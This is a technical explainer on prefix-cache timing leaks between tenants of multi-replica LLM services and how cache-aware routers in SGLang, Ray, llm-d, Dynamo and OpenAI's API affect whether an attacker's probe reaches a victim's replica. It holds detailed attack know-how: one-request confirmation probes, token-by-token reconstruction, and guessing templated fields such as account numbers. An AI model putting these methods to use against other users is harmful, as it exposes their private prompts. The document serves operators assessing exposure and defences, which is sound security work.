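# Cache-aware request routing and prefix-cache leakage between tenants

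## Prefix caches, replicas and how text leaks between tenants

Cache-aware routing is a way to distribute requests in a service that runs a large language model on several machines. The service keeps several replicas, each a running copy of the model with its own accelerator memory, and a router picks one for each request. A cache-aware router prefers a replica that has recently handled a prompt with the same beginning, because that replica can reuse its earlier work and start its answer sooner. If the service's customers, called tenants, share this stored work, a tenant who sends a text and gets an unusually fast answer can infer that somebody else recently sent the same text. Researchers have studied this leak since 2024, mostly on single replicas. In a service with many replicas, the router also determines whether the prying tenant's request reaches the one where the text is stored.

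### What the cache stores

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It handles a request in two stages, prefill and decode (Yan and Zhang, 2026, *Mirage*). Prefill processes the whole prompt in parallel and ends with the first output token. Decode then produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. During prefill, the model computes two lists of numbers for every prompt token in every layer, a "key" and a "value", and uses them whenever it processes a later token. The engine, the software that runs the model, keeps these lists in accelerator memory to avoid recomputing them at each step.

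Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. It consists mostly of queueing and prefill, so a longer prompt usually means a longer wait.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same first thousand tokens therefore have identical keys and values for those tokens, and an engine that has stored them from the first prompt in a prefix cache can reuse them for the second instead of recomputing them. A request is a hit if its beginning is in the cache and a miss otherwise.

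Requests can share cached entries only where their tokens match from the start, so similar wording is not enough. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *I Know What You Asked* with requests to translate a sentence. "Help me translate this sentence into English" and the same request for French share everything up to the last word. "Translate this sentence into English" shares nothing with either, because its first token is different. Wu and colleagues also put the storage at roughly a megabyte per token, which explains why entries do not last. When memory runs short, engines discard the least recently used ones.

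### How an engine recognises a beginning

Engines do not compare prompts word by word. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, cuts each prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and gives every block a lookup key (no relation to the "key" inside the model). Under the scheme in vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, that lookup key is a hash, a short fingerprint, of the previous block's key, the tokens in the block and any extra values that should keep entries apart. Leaving the extras aside, with block size $B$ and hash function $H$, the chain runs

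$$h_0 = H(t_0,\dots,t_{B-1}), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1},\, t_{jB},\dots,t_{(j+1)B-1}).$$

Since every key contains the one before it, changing one token changes the keys of its block and all later blocks. The engine looks up the new prompt's blocks in order and reuses results up to the first block it cannot find. A prompt that differs from a cached one starting at token 1,990 still matches 124 full blocks, while one that differs starting at token 5 matches none.

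vLLM also rounds matches down to whole blocks, because it caches only full blocks. In an example from its documentation with four-token blocks, a 14-token prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier prompt, but vLLM reuses only eight because just two of the four tokens in the third block match. SGLang, another open-source engine, stores prefixes in a tree and can match token by token, which changes how hard it is to guess an unknown text.

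### The size of the signal

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the gap between cache hits and misses with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on vLLM 0.26 and one Nvidia A100. For a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, the time to first token was 149.6 ms without the cache and 32.8 ms with it. For 1,447 tokens, it was 104.1 ms without the cache and 38.7 ms with it.

These experiments fail easily because a supposedly uncached request may hit cache entries left by an earlier trial. Addagada guarded against that by checking the server's hit counter, which showed a hit rate of 0.7% for the uncached requests. The times also come from the server's counters, so they exclude the network delay a real customer would see. When the experiment was repeated on a laptop with a different engine (llama.cpp) and a smaller model, 781 tokens took 1,861 ms uncached and 173 ms cached. The two systems share no code,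 so seeing the same effect in both is good evidence that it comes from prefix caching itself.

The A100 figures also show how small the timing signal is for short texts. If the saving of 116.8 ms over 2,119 tokens scales evenly, each 16-token block saves a little under one millisecond, which ordinary fluctuation on a busy server can hide.

Some services reveal cache hits without any need to measure response times. They report the number of cached tokens with each response, or charge less for them. For example, OpenAI advertises discounts of up to 95% on reused input in its guide to prompt caching.

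### Who the attacker is

The attacker in this literature is an ordinary customer. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), the main study of the leak across several replicas, assumes an attacker who has a few normal accounts and stays within the provider's rate limits. The attacker sees only the timing, content, usage fields and bills of their own requests. They cannot read server memory, and they do not know or control what other tenants send.

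An attacker uses a probe, a request that begins with a candidate text, to test whether that text is already in the cache. Probes are easy to build. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* that a customer can set the maximum output to one token, so that the response time is the time to first token.

### Confirming a text and reconstructing one

An attacker who has a complete candidate text can probe the cache to check whether anyone has sent it recently (confirmation). In reconstruction, the attacker uses probes to try to recover text they don't have.

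Confirming that a text is in the cache takes one request, however long the text is. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists some uses for this: a hit on a confidential system prompt (the standing instructions an application puts before each user's message) shows that the prompt is in active use, a hit on a purportedly leaked prompt distinguishes a genuine leak from a fake, and a hit on a particular document shows that some tenant is working with it. A hit doesn't identify which account sharing the cache used the text.

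An attacker has to reconstruct text by guessing, starting from a known beginning, trying continuations until one hits, then appending it and repeating. If the cache uses 16-token blocks, a guess hits only when all 16 tokens are right. For a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, Addagada puts the number of possible blocks at about $10^{83}$, which rules out blind search. Guessing is far easier when the cache matches token by token. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) recovered system prompts from SGLang this way, with about 111 queries per token and 89% accuracy.

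That was a controlled setting. Gu and colleagues tried extraction on commercial services and could not make it practical. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token makes every later guess useless because those guesses extend a prefix that nobody sent. They also could not simply repeat a measurement to average out the noise, because a probe puts its own candidate into the cache and the second attempt may hit because of the first. Song and colleagues flushed the cache between trials with batches of irrelevant requests, which added traffic.

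Sun and colleagues later recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted, through one commercial route. They list what such an attack needs beyond working confirmation: feedback precise enough to separate rival guesses, a way to discount the attacker's own cache entries, a stable route to an entry that stays in memory through many probes, a set of candidates that includes the truth, and a large enough budget. Confirmation can still work when any of these conditions fails.

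Prompts built from a template fall in between, and they are probably the case operators should worry about most. If an application fills in "Show transactions for account … in …", an attacker can use the same application and so knows every token except the field. An eight-digit account number leaves $10^8$ possibilities, and Addagada estimates $10^4$ to $10^6$ once the attacker knows a branch or issuer prefix. Checking one particular account again takes a single request, and block size doesn't help because the attacker supplies the entire block. In a simulation with a known template, Wu and colleagues extracted a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests in total.

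### Scoring an attacker who gets one try

Because a probe contaminates the cache, the fair test of an attack is how well it does with a single probe per text. Sun and Xiao use the one-shot advantage for this:

$$\text{advantage} = \Pr(\text{answers "cached"} \mid \text{cached}) - \Pr(\text{answers "cached"} \mid \text{not cached}).$$

Suppose an attacker probes 100 cached texts and answers "cached" for 90 of them, then probes 100 uncached texts and answers "cached" for 5. The attacker's advantage is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. An attacker who always answers "cached" scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one who tosses a coin, and a perfect attacker scores 1.

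The advantage differs from the chance that a positive answer is right, which also depends on how many of the candidates are cached. If the same attacker tests 10,000 candidates of which 100 are cached, they get 90 correct positives and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of their positives are true. A high advantage is most dangerous when the attacker has a short list of candidates and good reason to suspect they are cached.

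### Salts, and where tenants still share a cache

A salt is a tenant-specific value that the engine mixes into the cache keys. vLLM accepts one with each request and includes it in the hash of the first block. Each block's key depends on the one before it, so a different first key changes every later key, and identical texts from two tenants no longer match. Addagada derives the salt from a server secret and the tenant's identity so that an attacker cannot work out another tenant's value. With salts, tenants can no longer reuse each other's cached work, even for the long public instructions that many prompts share.

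In vLLM the salt is optional, so a self-hosted service that does not set it shares one cache among all its tenants. The large commercial providers have moved toward separating customers' caches. In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caches shared among all customers at 7 of 17 providers, and at least five providers made changes after learning of the results. OpenAI now states that organizations do not share caches. Anthropic gives the same rule in its *Prompt caching* documentation, and on some platforms it also separates caches by workspace.

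This isolation applies only between provider accounts, and one account can serve many people. Relays, which resell access to several providers' models, often forward all their customers' requests under a single credential. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source relay gateways and found that none assigned customers separate provider credentials by default. Under a shared credential, all five let one customer observe another's cache hits. On the commercial relay OpenRouter, they found cache hits between accounts for 12 of 28 model labels, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic. An application that serves its own users through one provider account faces a similar risk, and OpenAI warns developers in its guide about "cache-hit probing" between their users.

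### What changes with many replicas

On a single replica, an attacker's probe for a cached text always reaches the cache that holds it. When there are many replicas, each with its own cache, the probe has to be routed to one that holds the text.

The probe has to reach a replica that holds the victim's text, a condition called co-location. OpenAI says its cached states are stored on individual machines, and a request can reuse one only if it arrives at a machine that has it. Gu and colleagues seem to have encountered this constraint when testing services from outside. At most of the services where they detected caching, they could detect it after the victim sent a prompt just once. For the text-embedding services of OpenAI and Azure, they needed 25 victim requests, which they suggest was because requests were routed randomly among servers with separate caches.

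Once the probe reaches the replica that holds the victim's text, the attacker must still be able to detect the hit from the timing of the probe or of other requests sent around it. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, found that the gap in time to first token between hits and misses widens with longer shared prefixes and larger models, and closes as the request rate rises, because queueing delays come to dominate. Heavy traffic can also push the victim's text out of memory before the probe arrives.

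The attacker's advantage is multiplied by the probability that the probe reaches the victim's replica. If the earlier attacker, with advantage 0.85, reaches that replica half the time and the probe otherwise looks like any other miss, the attacker answers "cached" for 47.5% of cached texts (half of 90% plus half of 5%) and still for 5% of the others. This halves the advantage to 0.425.

Routing affects both factors. If the router ignores the cache and spreads requests evenly over $N$ replicas, a probe has a $1/N$ chance of reaching the replica that holds the victim's text. A cache-aware router raises that chance because it tends to send a probe to whichever replica has already processed the probe's opening tokens, and the attacker does not need to know which replica that is. The router also determines how much other work each replica does, which affects how clearly a hit stands out and how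 long the text stays in memory. These effects depend on tenants sharing a cache. If each tenant has its own salt, a probe for another tenant's text misses on every replica, including the one that stores the text.

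## Find out how the router chooses a replica

An operator can infer little from the label "cache-aware", because the rules for choosing a replica vary widely between projects and between versions of one project. The biggest difference is in how the router tracks what each replica has cached. Some routers record which prompts they sent to each replica (remembered state). Others receive a message from the engine whenever it stores or discards a block (reported state). Others don't track the cache, and instead send prompts with the same opening tokens, or requests with the same session ID, to the same replica. Many services still use routers that ignore the prompt.

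### Routers that keep their own record

SGLang's router worked from remembered state until at least the spring of 2026. It keeps a tree of the prompts it has sent to each replica. According to SGLang's documentation of November 2025, it handles an incoming request like this:

1. It compares the loads of the busiest and the least busy replica, $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$, counted in requests. The fleet counts as unbalanced if $L_{\max} - L_{\min} > 32$ and also $L_{\max} > 1.0001 \times L_{\min}$.
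2. If the fleet is unbalanced, the request goes to the least busy replica, whatever that replica has cached.
3. If the fleet is balanced, the router finds the replica whose tree matches the largest share of the prompt. The request goes there if the share is above 0.5.
4. If no replica matches that much, the request goes to the one with the most free cache space.

Step 2 is a saturation override, a rule that turns off cache affinity (the preference for the replica that holds the cached text) when load gets too high. SGLang checks load across the whole fleet, so too many requests on any one replica turn off cache affinity for every request, even if the victim's replica is idle.

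By April 2026 the router had become the SGLang Model Gateway, and its documented defaults had changed to a match threshold of 0.3, a load difference of 64 and a load ratio of 1.5. The old ratio of 1.0001 had almost no effect, because on a fleet of ordinary size any difference above the old limit of 32 also satisfies the ratio. The new ratio matters under heavy traffic. For example, if the busiest replica has 300 requests and the least busy has 220, the difference of 80 exceeds both the old and new limits, but 300 is less than 1.5 times 220. The old defaults would send the next request to the least busy replica, while the new ones would still choose the replica by cache match. An upgrade can therefore make a probe more likely to reach the victim's replica even if nobody changes the configuration. The sample command in the April documentation sets 0.5, 32 and 1.5, so an operator who pasted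 it is using neither set of defaults.

SMG's *Cache-Aware Routing* describes the same gateway under its abbreviated name. It says the tree holds raw text for HTTP requests and token IDs for requests over gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs. It also calls the tree "multi-tenant", which a security reviewer could easily misread, because the tree tracks what each replica has cached and nothing in the documented rule separates one customer's prompts from another's.

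Ray Serve, Ray's model-serving library, has an optional router built on the same idea. According to Ray's *Prefix-aware routing*, a replica needs to match only 10% of the prompt to be chosen. If no replica matches that much, the request goes to the one with the least cached text on record. If the router has no record at all, it picks two replicas at random and uses the less loaded one, a method called "power of two choices".

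Ray's router also compares the longest and shortest queues, but the threshold for that comparison is infinite by default, so load never overrides cache affinity unless the operator sets a number. Ray's deployment example sets it to 5, so services that copy the example behave very differently under load from those that keep the default. By default, the router also never removes old entries from the tree. *Optimizing LLM Serving Efficiency*, from Anyscale, the company behind Ray, describes the resulting weakness: the router assumes that prefixes it has seen remain cached, which becomes less true the longer a service runs and the more requests it handles at once.

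The variant of cache-aware routing in the vLLM production stack, a package for running vLLM on a cluster, is named "prefixaware". vLLM's tutorial *Prefix Aware Routing* demonstrates it with two instances and two questions. The second question repeats the first and adds a sentence, and the router sends both to the same instance. The tutorial doesn't give a match threshold or load limit, so an operator has to find those in the code or by testing.

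llm-d, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes clusters, offers both remembered and reported state. Its remembered version, the "approximate" index in llm-d's *Prefix-Cache Aware Routing*, works without a tokenizer. The router estimates token boundaries from character counts, cuts the prompt into blocks of about 16 tokens, and hashes them in a chain much as vLLM does. It then looks up which replicas recently received those blocks and scores each replica by the share of the prompt's blocks that match. After choosing one, it records the new prompt's blocks under that replica, on the assumption that the engine will cache them.

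The router's record of cached texts can stop matching what the replicas hold. If the engine has discarded a text that the router still has on record, a probe goes to the right replica but misses, and the attacker learns nothing from reaching it. If the router drops its record while the engine still holds the text, the text remains exposed, but the router no longer steers probes to the replica that holds it.

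Running several copies of the router causes a similar gap if each copy keeps its own record. A probe may find no trace of the victim's request if a different copy handled that request. According to SMG, separate trees reduce cache efficiency by 10 to 20%, and it offers synchronization to remove this loss. Ray's router copies share one tree, so the victim's request and the probe use the same record whichever copies handle them.

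### Routers that receive reports from the engines

With llm-d's "precise" index, the engines publish an event each time they add or evict a block. The router tokenizes each prompt, computes the block keys, and looks up which replicas hold them. According to llm-d's *Precise Prefix Cache Routing*, it scores each replica on the longest unbroken run of cached blocks from the start of the prompt, with different weights for accelerator memory and slower storage. The router then combines that score with measures of load. Every router copy subscribes to every engine, so they all build the same index.

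After a routing decision, the index doesn't show the new text until the engine reports its first event. Until then, a request with the same beginning may go to a different replica. llm-d can avoid this delay by having the router write provisional entries as soon as it chooses a replica. The delay rarely protects a victim, since an attacker who probes minutes later finds an up-to-date index. Reported state is the more dependable way to locate a text that is still in memory.

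The production stack's "kvaware" mode also chooses a replica based on what is actually in the cache. In version 0.1.6, it gets this information through LMCache, a separate caching layer in which every instance needs its own ID. vLLM's *KV Cache Aware Routing* repeats the two-question demonstration and again documents no thresholds.

SGLang has also moved to reported state. According to its November 2026 documentation, the current router builds the tree from events that the engines publish, which the operator has to enable when launching each server. The router sends a request to the replica with the longest cached prefix, provided the match reaches a minimum number of tokens rather than a minimum share of the prompt, as the old rule required. If no replica qualifies, or the preferred one has reached its admission limit, the router falls back to power of two choices. In an optional "balanced"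 mode, it also leaves the preferred replica when that replica is much more loaded than an alternative. The guide names the settings that control this behavior but doesn't give their default values, so the thresholds from November 2025 and April 2026 can't be used to infer those of a current installation.

Dynamo, NVIDIA's open-source serving framework, has no match threshold. Its cache-aware mode calculates a cost for every replica and picks the cheapest. With the default weights, the formula in NVIDIA's *Routing Concepts* comes down to

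$$\text{cost} = (P + n - c) + (D + m).$$

All quantities are in blocks. $P$ is the prompt work already assigned to the replica, $n$ is the length of the new prompt, and $c$ is the part of that prompt the replica has cached. $D$ is the memory occupied by requests already running there, and $m$ is the memory the new request will add.

If $m$ is the same everywhere, a replica with the text cached beats one without it as long as its existing load, $P + D$, is higher by fewer than $c$ blocks. The cache's advantage therefore grows with the length of the text. At 16 tokens per block, a cached text of 2,000 tokens offsets 125 blocks of extra load, and one of 20,000 tokens offsets 1,250. The formula therefore implies that a probe for a long document is harder to divert from the victim's replica than a probe for a short message. NVIDIA's *KV-Aware Routing* describes the same trade-off from the operator's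 side, noting that a replica with the cached text can lose to one with less of it cached.

NVIDIA's *Configuration and Tuning* (July 2026) describes a router that gives a replica full credit for text cached in accelerator memory, 0.75 for text moved to the host computer's memory and 0.25 for text on disk. A "temperature" setting can make the choice partly random. At the default of 0, the router always picks the replica with the best score.

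Dynamo's cache-aware mode is also optional. NVIDIA's *Router Guide* lists round-robin, which uses the replicas in turn, as the default. In cache-aware mode without events from the engines, the router scores replicas on load alone, unless the operator configures it to predict the cache from its own routing decisions. Those predictions expire after 120 seconds by default. The router would then no longer favor the victim's replica for a probe sent five minutes after the victim's request, unless a later request had restored the entry. The engine might still have the text cached.

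Dynamo's settings have changed quickly too. In an earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Configuration and Tuning*, from May 2026, the cache weight has a different name and the router queue is on by default. By July, the queue was off unless the operator set a threshold.

Ray now also has a router of this type. Anyscale describes a KVAwareRouter that collects events from vLLM, uses Dynamo's index to calculate the overlap, and weighs that overlap against each replica's remaining work. A Ray service could therefore be running either the older text tree with no load limit or the newer router, and the class name in the configuration shows which one.

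### llm-d's default and its saturation override

llm-d changed its default rule in 2026. Mitra, Gharaibeh and colleagues, in *Sticky Until Saturated*, explain the new rule and their reasons for it. The old default added up four scores: prefix match with weight 3, and queue length, memory use and a term for spreading uncached requests with weight 2 each. Its behavior was hard to predict. They also wanted to stop traffic from piling up on replicas with popular prefixes, which happens when a router follows the cache too closely. The new default works in three steps.

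To filter the replicas, the router calculates the share of the incoming prompt that each one has cached. Replicas with at least 80% cached are "warm", and only they remain candidates. If no replica is warm, all of them remain candidates.

The router estimates each replica's delay by dividing the number of prompt tokens waiting there by the rate at which the replica can process them. If the best warm replica's estimated delay exceeds the best cold one's by more than 18 seconds, the router applies a saturation override, ignoring the filter and considering every replica.

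**The choice by load.** Among the remaining candidates, the router picks the one with the lowest score

$$s_r = U_r + n\,(1 - h_r),$$

where $U_r$ is the number of uncached prompt tokens already waiting on replica $r$, $n$ is the length of the new prompt and $h_r$ is the share of it that $r$ has cached. The second term is the work that this request would add.

The load measure covers only prompts that still need processing. With the default settings, the router stops counting a request's tokens when the first piece of the answer arrives. A replica that is generating long answers but has no prompts waiting therefore looks idle and keeps its affinity. For services with short prompts and long answers, Mitra and colleagues combine the same filter with a count of active requests.

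At llm-d's default processing rate of 15,928 tokens per second, 18 seconds corresponds to a backlog of about 286,700 tokens, or 40 wholly uncached prompts of 7,200 tokens each. Mitra and colleagues derived the limit from the time one replica needs for a full batch. In their tests with Qwen3-32B on two H100s, 8,192 tokens took 0.40 seconds, a rate of 20,480 tokens per second. They accepted a delay of 14 seconds, which gives 286,720 tokens. llm-d's calibration script measures the rate through the complete request path and gets a lower figure, so the default limit for the same backlog is 18 seconds.

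That backlog takes different amounts of time to clear on different hardware. Mitra and colleagues measured 39,065 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120B on one H100. If an operator keeps the default rate on that system, the override starts when the gap reaches about 7 seconds of actual work. On a system slower than the configured rate, the router would keep choosing the warm replica even after the gap passed the configured 18 seconds. Estimating exposure on llm-d therefore requires both the configured processing rate and the time limit.

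In one benchmark, Mitra and colleagues compared the new rule, which has the override, with the old blend, which doesn't. Eight replicas served 150 different system prompts of 6,000 tokens, each followed by a 1,200-token question. The system prompt alone makes up 83% of such a request, just enough to pass the filter. Above roughly 20 requests per second, both rules kept cache hit rates of about 90 to 95%. Above 50 per second, the new rule fell to between 70 and 73%, while the old blend stayed at 96 to 97%. They attribute the drop to the override moving requests off warm replicas. They ran each configuration once and included no attacker, but the test does show that the override diverts a substantial share of traffic from warm replicas only near saturation.

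In another test, the shared beginning was 250 tokens and the user's own text about 1,000. A new conversation could match at most about a quarter of its prompt, so the filter never applied and the router chose a replica by load alone. This doesn't protect against a probe, because the match is measured as a share of the incoming prompt, which the attacker writes. If a probe consists almost entirely of the candidate text, far more than 80% of it will match on the replica that holds that text.

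For prompts with images, llm-d lowers the match threshold to 0.6 and raises the time limit to 36 seconds. Another variant predicts delays with a trained model, breaks affinity at 5 seconds and chooses among the candidates by weighted random draw, whereas the standard rule always takes the best score. The filter also has an `explorationProbability` setting, which, judging by its name, lets some requests bypass the warm replicas. Mitra and colleagues kept it at 0 throughout.

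### Routing on a hash or a session ID

A router can send similar prompts to the same replica without any record of the cache by calculating the destination from the request itself. OpenAI documents such a rule for its API. Within one organization and processing region, the router chooses a machine based on current load, a hash of the prompt's initial tokens, and an optional developer-supplied `prompt_cache_key`. The number of tokens hashed varies by model. A forum post, *Understanding "prompt_cache_keys" in query efficiency*, gives a figure of around 256 for an earlier version of the rule.

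The hash covers only the prompt's opening tokens, so private text later in the prompt doesn't affect it. If an application starts every request with the same long instructions, all its users' requests share one hash, and a probe from one user is first routed to the same machine as everyone else's requests. But OpenAI warns that traffic above 15 requests per minute can overflow to other machines. In a busy application, many machines may then hold the shared instructions while only one or a few hold a particular user's text, and the hash doesn't determine which of them a probe reaches.

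Before GPT-5.6, the key influenced routing, and OpenAI advised developers to split busy traffic over several keys. From GPT-5.6 on, routing no longer requires the key, and its purpose is to keep groups of users from reusing each other's cached prefixes.

Session routing chooses a replica using an ID that the client sends with each request. vLLM's *Router Logic* describes a session router in the production stack that reads the ID from the request header and, if there is none, sends the request to the server with the lowest request rate. Ray offers consistent hashing, which maps each session ID to one replica and moves few sessions when the number of replicas changes. If the router calculates the replica from the ID alone, an attacker cannot use a probe's text to steer it to the victim's replica. But an attacker who can invent session IDs can use new ones to reach other replicas.

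Dynamo's session option, which is off by default, differs in that the router chooses a replica for a session's first request in the usual way, then binds the session to that replica. In cache-aware mode, a probe that opens a new session therefore still goes through the cost formula and can reach the replica that has cached the victim's text.

### Rules that ignore the prompt

Of the remaining rules, random choice and round-robin ignore both the prompt and the load, while power of two choices and "least loaded" choose based on how busy the replicas are. SGLang's gateway also has a "bucket" policy that divides replicas into load groups. Under any of these rules, shared text doesn't make a probe and a victim's request more likely to reach the same replica.

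Several services use such a rule even though nobody chose it. Round-robin is Dynamo's default. SGLang's built-in data parallelism, which runs several copies of the model under one server, can only balance load, and SGLang recommends its separate router instead. A plain Kubernetes service in front of the replicas, which Mitra and colleagues used as their baseline, bypasses the cache-aware router.

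A mode's name can also suggest cache-aware routing when the router gives no credit for cached text. Dynamo's `--load-aware` preset turns on the "kv" mode, which cache-aware routing also uses, but sets that credit to zero. vLLM has at least two routers, the one in its production stack and the vLLM Router, which was derived from a fork of SGLang's gateway and which vLLM expects to diverge further. The vLLM Router's thresholds may resemble SGLang's, but an operator should read them from the installed version.

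### One request under two rules

An invented example shows how differently two cache-aware routers can treat the same probe. Four replicas serve an application whose standard instructions take up 3,400 tokens. An attacker sends a 4,000-token probe that contains the instructions, then 560 tokens that match a victim's text, then 40 tokens of the attacker's own. Replica A has cached only the instructions, which make up 85% of the probe. Replica B has also cached the victim's text, so it matches 99%. Replicas C and D have cached none of the probe.

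| Replica | Share of the probe cached | Requests, low load | Waiting tokens, low load | Requests, high load | Waiting tokens, high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 6 | 400 | 95 | 310,000 |
| B (victim's text) | 99% | 9 | 700 | 120 | 330,000 |
| C | 0% | 5 | 300 | 60 | 15,000 |
| D | 0% | 4 | 0 | 40 | 10,000 |

With its April 2026 defaults, SGLang treats the fleet as balanced at low load, because the busiest and least busy replicas differ by five requests, far below the threshold of 64. It sends the probe to B, which has the largest match, well above 0.3. At high load, the difference is 80 and the ratio is 3, so both conditions for imbalance hold, and the probe goes to D and misses. If B had 90 requests and A had no more than 90, the difference would be 50. The April defaults would then send the probe to B, while the November 2025 defaults would send it to D.

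Under llm-d's default, A and B both pass the 80% filter at low load. A's score is 400 waiting tokens plus the 600 it would have to compute, or 1,000. B's is 700 plus 40, or 740, so the probe goes to B. B gets the probe only while its backlog exceeds A's by fewer than 560 tokens, the length of the victim's text. One more uncached prompt of 1,000 tokens waiting on B would send the probe to A, even with the whole fleet almost idle. SGLang's rule always picks the replica with the largest match in a balanced fleet, so a small difference in backlog wouldn't divert the probe or protect the victim.

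At high load, llm-d estimates a delay of 19.5 seconds for A, the better of the two warm replicas, and 0.6 seconds for D. The gap of 18.8 seconds exceeds the limit, so all four replicas become candidates. D has the lowest score, 10,000 plus 4,000, so it gets the probe. If only B were overloaded, the override would not apply and the router would choose A. The attacker would then hit the public instructions but miss the victim's text.

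Ray's older router, with its default settings, would pick B in both situations because no load limit applies. SGLang's current router would also pick B in both, provided B is below its admission limit, the match exceeds the minimum, and "balanced" mode is off.

### What to look up in a configuration

An operator should take the values from the running router's startup flags or configuration file and note the router's version, because the documentation may describe a different release. The table gives the documented behavior as a starting point. In the table, "Tenant" refers only to the choice of replica. A cache key can separate tenants even where the router does not, and Dynamo's experimental option to include a salt in load tracking does not change the cache lookup.

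| Router | What text it matches | When affinity applies | What breaks affinity | Random choice | Tenant in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang gateway, April 2026 | Prompts it sent earlier, as text or token IDs | Match above 30% of the prompt (`--cache-threshold`) | Load gap above 64 requests and ratio above 1.5 (`--balance-abs-threshold`, `--balance-rel-threshold`) | None in the documented rule | No |
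| SGLang router, November 2026 | Prefixes the engines report | Minimum number of tokens (`--cache-affinity-min-matched-tokens`) | Admission limit; also relative load in "balanced" mode | In the fallback | No |
| Ray prefix router | Text it sent earlier | Match of at least 10% (`match_rate_threshold`) | Nothing by default (`imbalanced_threshold` is infinite) | In the fallback | No |
| llm-d default, 2026 | Estimated or exact token blocks, depending on the index | Match of at least 80% (`affinityThreshold`) | Estimated delay more than 18 s above a cold replica's (`maxTTFTPenaltyMs`, `peakPrefillThroughput`) | None with the standard picker; check `explorationProbability` | No |
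| Dynamo, "kv" mode, July 2026 | Token blocks the engines report, or predictions | Any cached block lowers the cost | Extra load greater than the cached credit | None at temperature 0 (`--router-temperature`) | No |
| OpenAI API | Hash of the initial tokens | Same hash; no share of the prompt documented | Machine load, with overflow possible above 15 requests per minute | Not documented | Organization; also `prompt_cache_key` before GPT-5.6 |

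## Estimate the chance that a probe reaches the victim's replica

Once an operator knows the router's rule, they can estimate the probability of co-location, $\pi$. A single probe's one-shot advantage cannot exceed $\pi$, however clear the timing is. If the router ignores the prompt, the operator can find $\pi$ by counting. For cache-aware routers, $\pi$ depends on how much of the probe matches, how busy the replicas are and how many of them hold the same opening text.

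### Routers that ignore the text

Under random, even routing over $N$ replicas, a single probe has a $1/N$ chance of reaching the one that holds the victim's text. With $i$ independent probes, the chance that at least one of them reaches it is

$$1 - (1 - 1/N)^i.$$

With eight replicas, one probe succeeds 12.5% of the time, and the attacker needs 18 probes to pass 90%.

Those 18 probes are much less useful than the formula suggests, because each one leaves its own copy of the candidate in the cache, and with only eight replicas, at least ten of the probes must reach a replica that an earlier one already visited. Sun and Xiao's later paper on a defense for services with many replicas, *Isonomy* (2026), points out that sending the probes almost simultaneously doesn't avoid the problem.

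Take an attacker who can tell a hit from a miss perfectly and answers "cached" if any probe hits. With $i$ probes, this attacker's advantage is

$$\frac{i}{N}\,\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\left(1 - \frac{j}{N}\right).$$

The product is the chance that all the probes went to different replicas, and $i/N$ is the chance that one of those replicas is the victim's. On eight replicas, the advantage is 0.125 with one probe, 0.22 with two and 0.25 with three. It then falls to 0.13 with five and almost zero with eight, because the attacker's probes increasingly hit copies cached by their own earlier probes.

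An attacker who can send each probe to a different replica does far better, because no probe hits a cached copy left by an earlier one and $N$ probes search the whole fleet. Round robin makes this easy on a quiet service, since with eight replicas, eight requests in a row visit every one. Under round robin, the $1/N$ chance of reaching the victim's replica is also only an average. With four replicas, a probe always reaches the victim's replica if exactly three other requests arrive between the victim's request and the probe, but never if fewer do.

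A probe is also more likely to reach a copy of text that the victim sends repeatedly. Each turn of a conversation usually resends the earlier turns, and random routing spreads the copies across the fleet. With eight replicas, a single probe for the conversation's opening has a 49% chance of reaching a copy after five turns and a 96% chance after 25, if the engines have discarded nothing. A system prompt in constant use will be on practically every replica, so random routing hardly protects it.

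Gu and colleagues used this effect to test commercial services whose routing they did not know. Before each probe, a victim account sent the same 5,000-token prompt once. If the timings did not differ significantly, they repeated the test with five victim requests, and then with 25. The embedding services of OpenAI and Azure needed 25. Random routing over 30 servers, for example, would explain this, because it gives a probe a 16% chance of a hit after five victim requests and a 57% chance after 25.

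With 250 timings of each kind and a very strict significance threshold, their test could detect caching only if roughly 28% or more of the probes hit the cache, even if timing perfectly separated hits from misses. After a single victim request, random routing would reach 28% only with three servers or fewer. The other services where one victim request was enough therefore probably had very few separate caches for the tested model, a cache that all servers shared, or a router that sent matching prompts to the same server.

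### How cache affinity raises the chance

In a balanced fleet, a cache-aware router sends a probe with a correct candidate to the victim's replica, so $\pi$ is close to 1 regardless of the number of replicas. A probe with a wrong candidate may go to any replica, but this doesn't hurt the attack because no replica holds that candidate.

An attacker who uses the same application as the victim can reach the victim's replica even with a wrong guess, because their requests share a system prompt. This helps with reconstruction, where most guesses are wrong. In the benchmark that Mitra and colleagues ran with 150 long system prompts, each replica came to hold a stable subset of the prompts and serve the requests that used them. Under that division, everyone who uses a given application shares a replica.

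Mitra and colleagues found that a small change in the load limit could end this division, leaving every replica in the same fleet cycling through all the system prompts and repeatedly evicting some to cache others. Shorter system prompts may not bring their users to the same replica at all. The 250-token instructions in the team's other test fell short of llm-d's threshold, although they would have passed that of Ray's older router.

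The threshold also limits how much unmatched text a probe can carry. If $m$ tokens match and the router requires a share $\theta$ of the prompt, the probe can contain at most

$$u = m\left(\frac{1}{\theta} - 1\right)$$

other tokens. For a match of 1,024 tokens and llm-d's 0.8, that is 256 tokens, making a probe of 1,280 in total. SGLang's April 2026 threshold of 0.3 allows about 2,390 and Ray's 0.1 allows 9,216. An attacker who writes the whole prompt can easily stay within any of these limits. It is harder through an application that adds its own text after the user's, such as retrieved documents, because the attacker cannot remove those tokens.

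Even past llm-d's limit, routing still favors the victim's replica, because the default score counts the tokens each replica would have to compute and the victim's has 1,024 fewer. That difference is enough to send the probe there when the fleet is idle, but on a busy fleet, a single uncached prompt of a few thousand tokens waiting at the victim's replica outweighs it.

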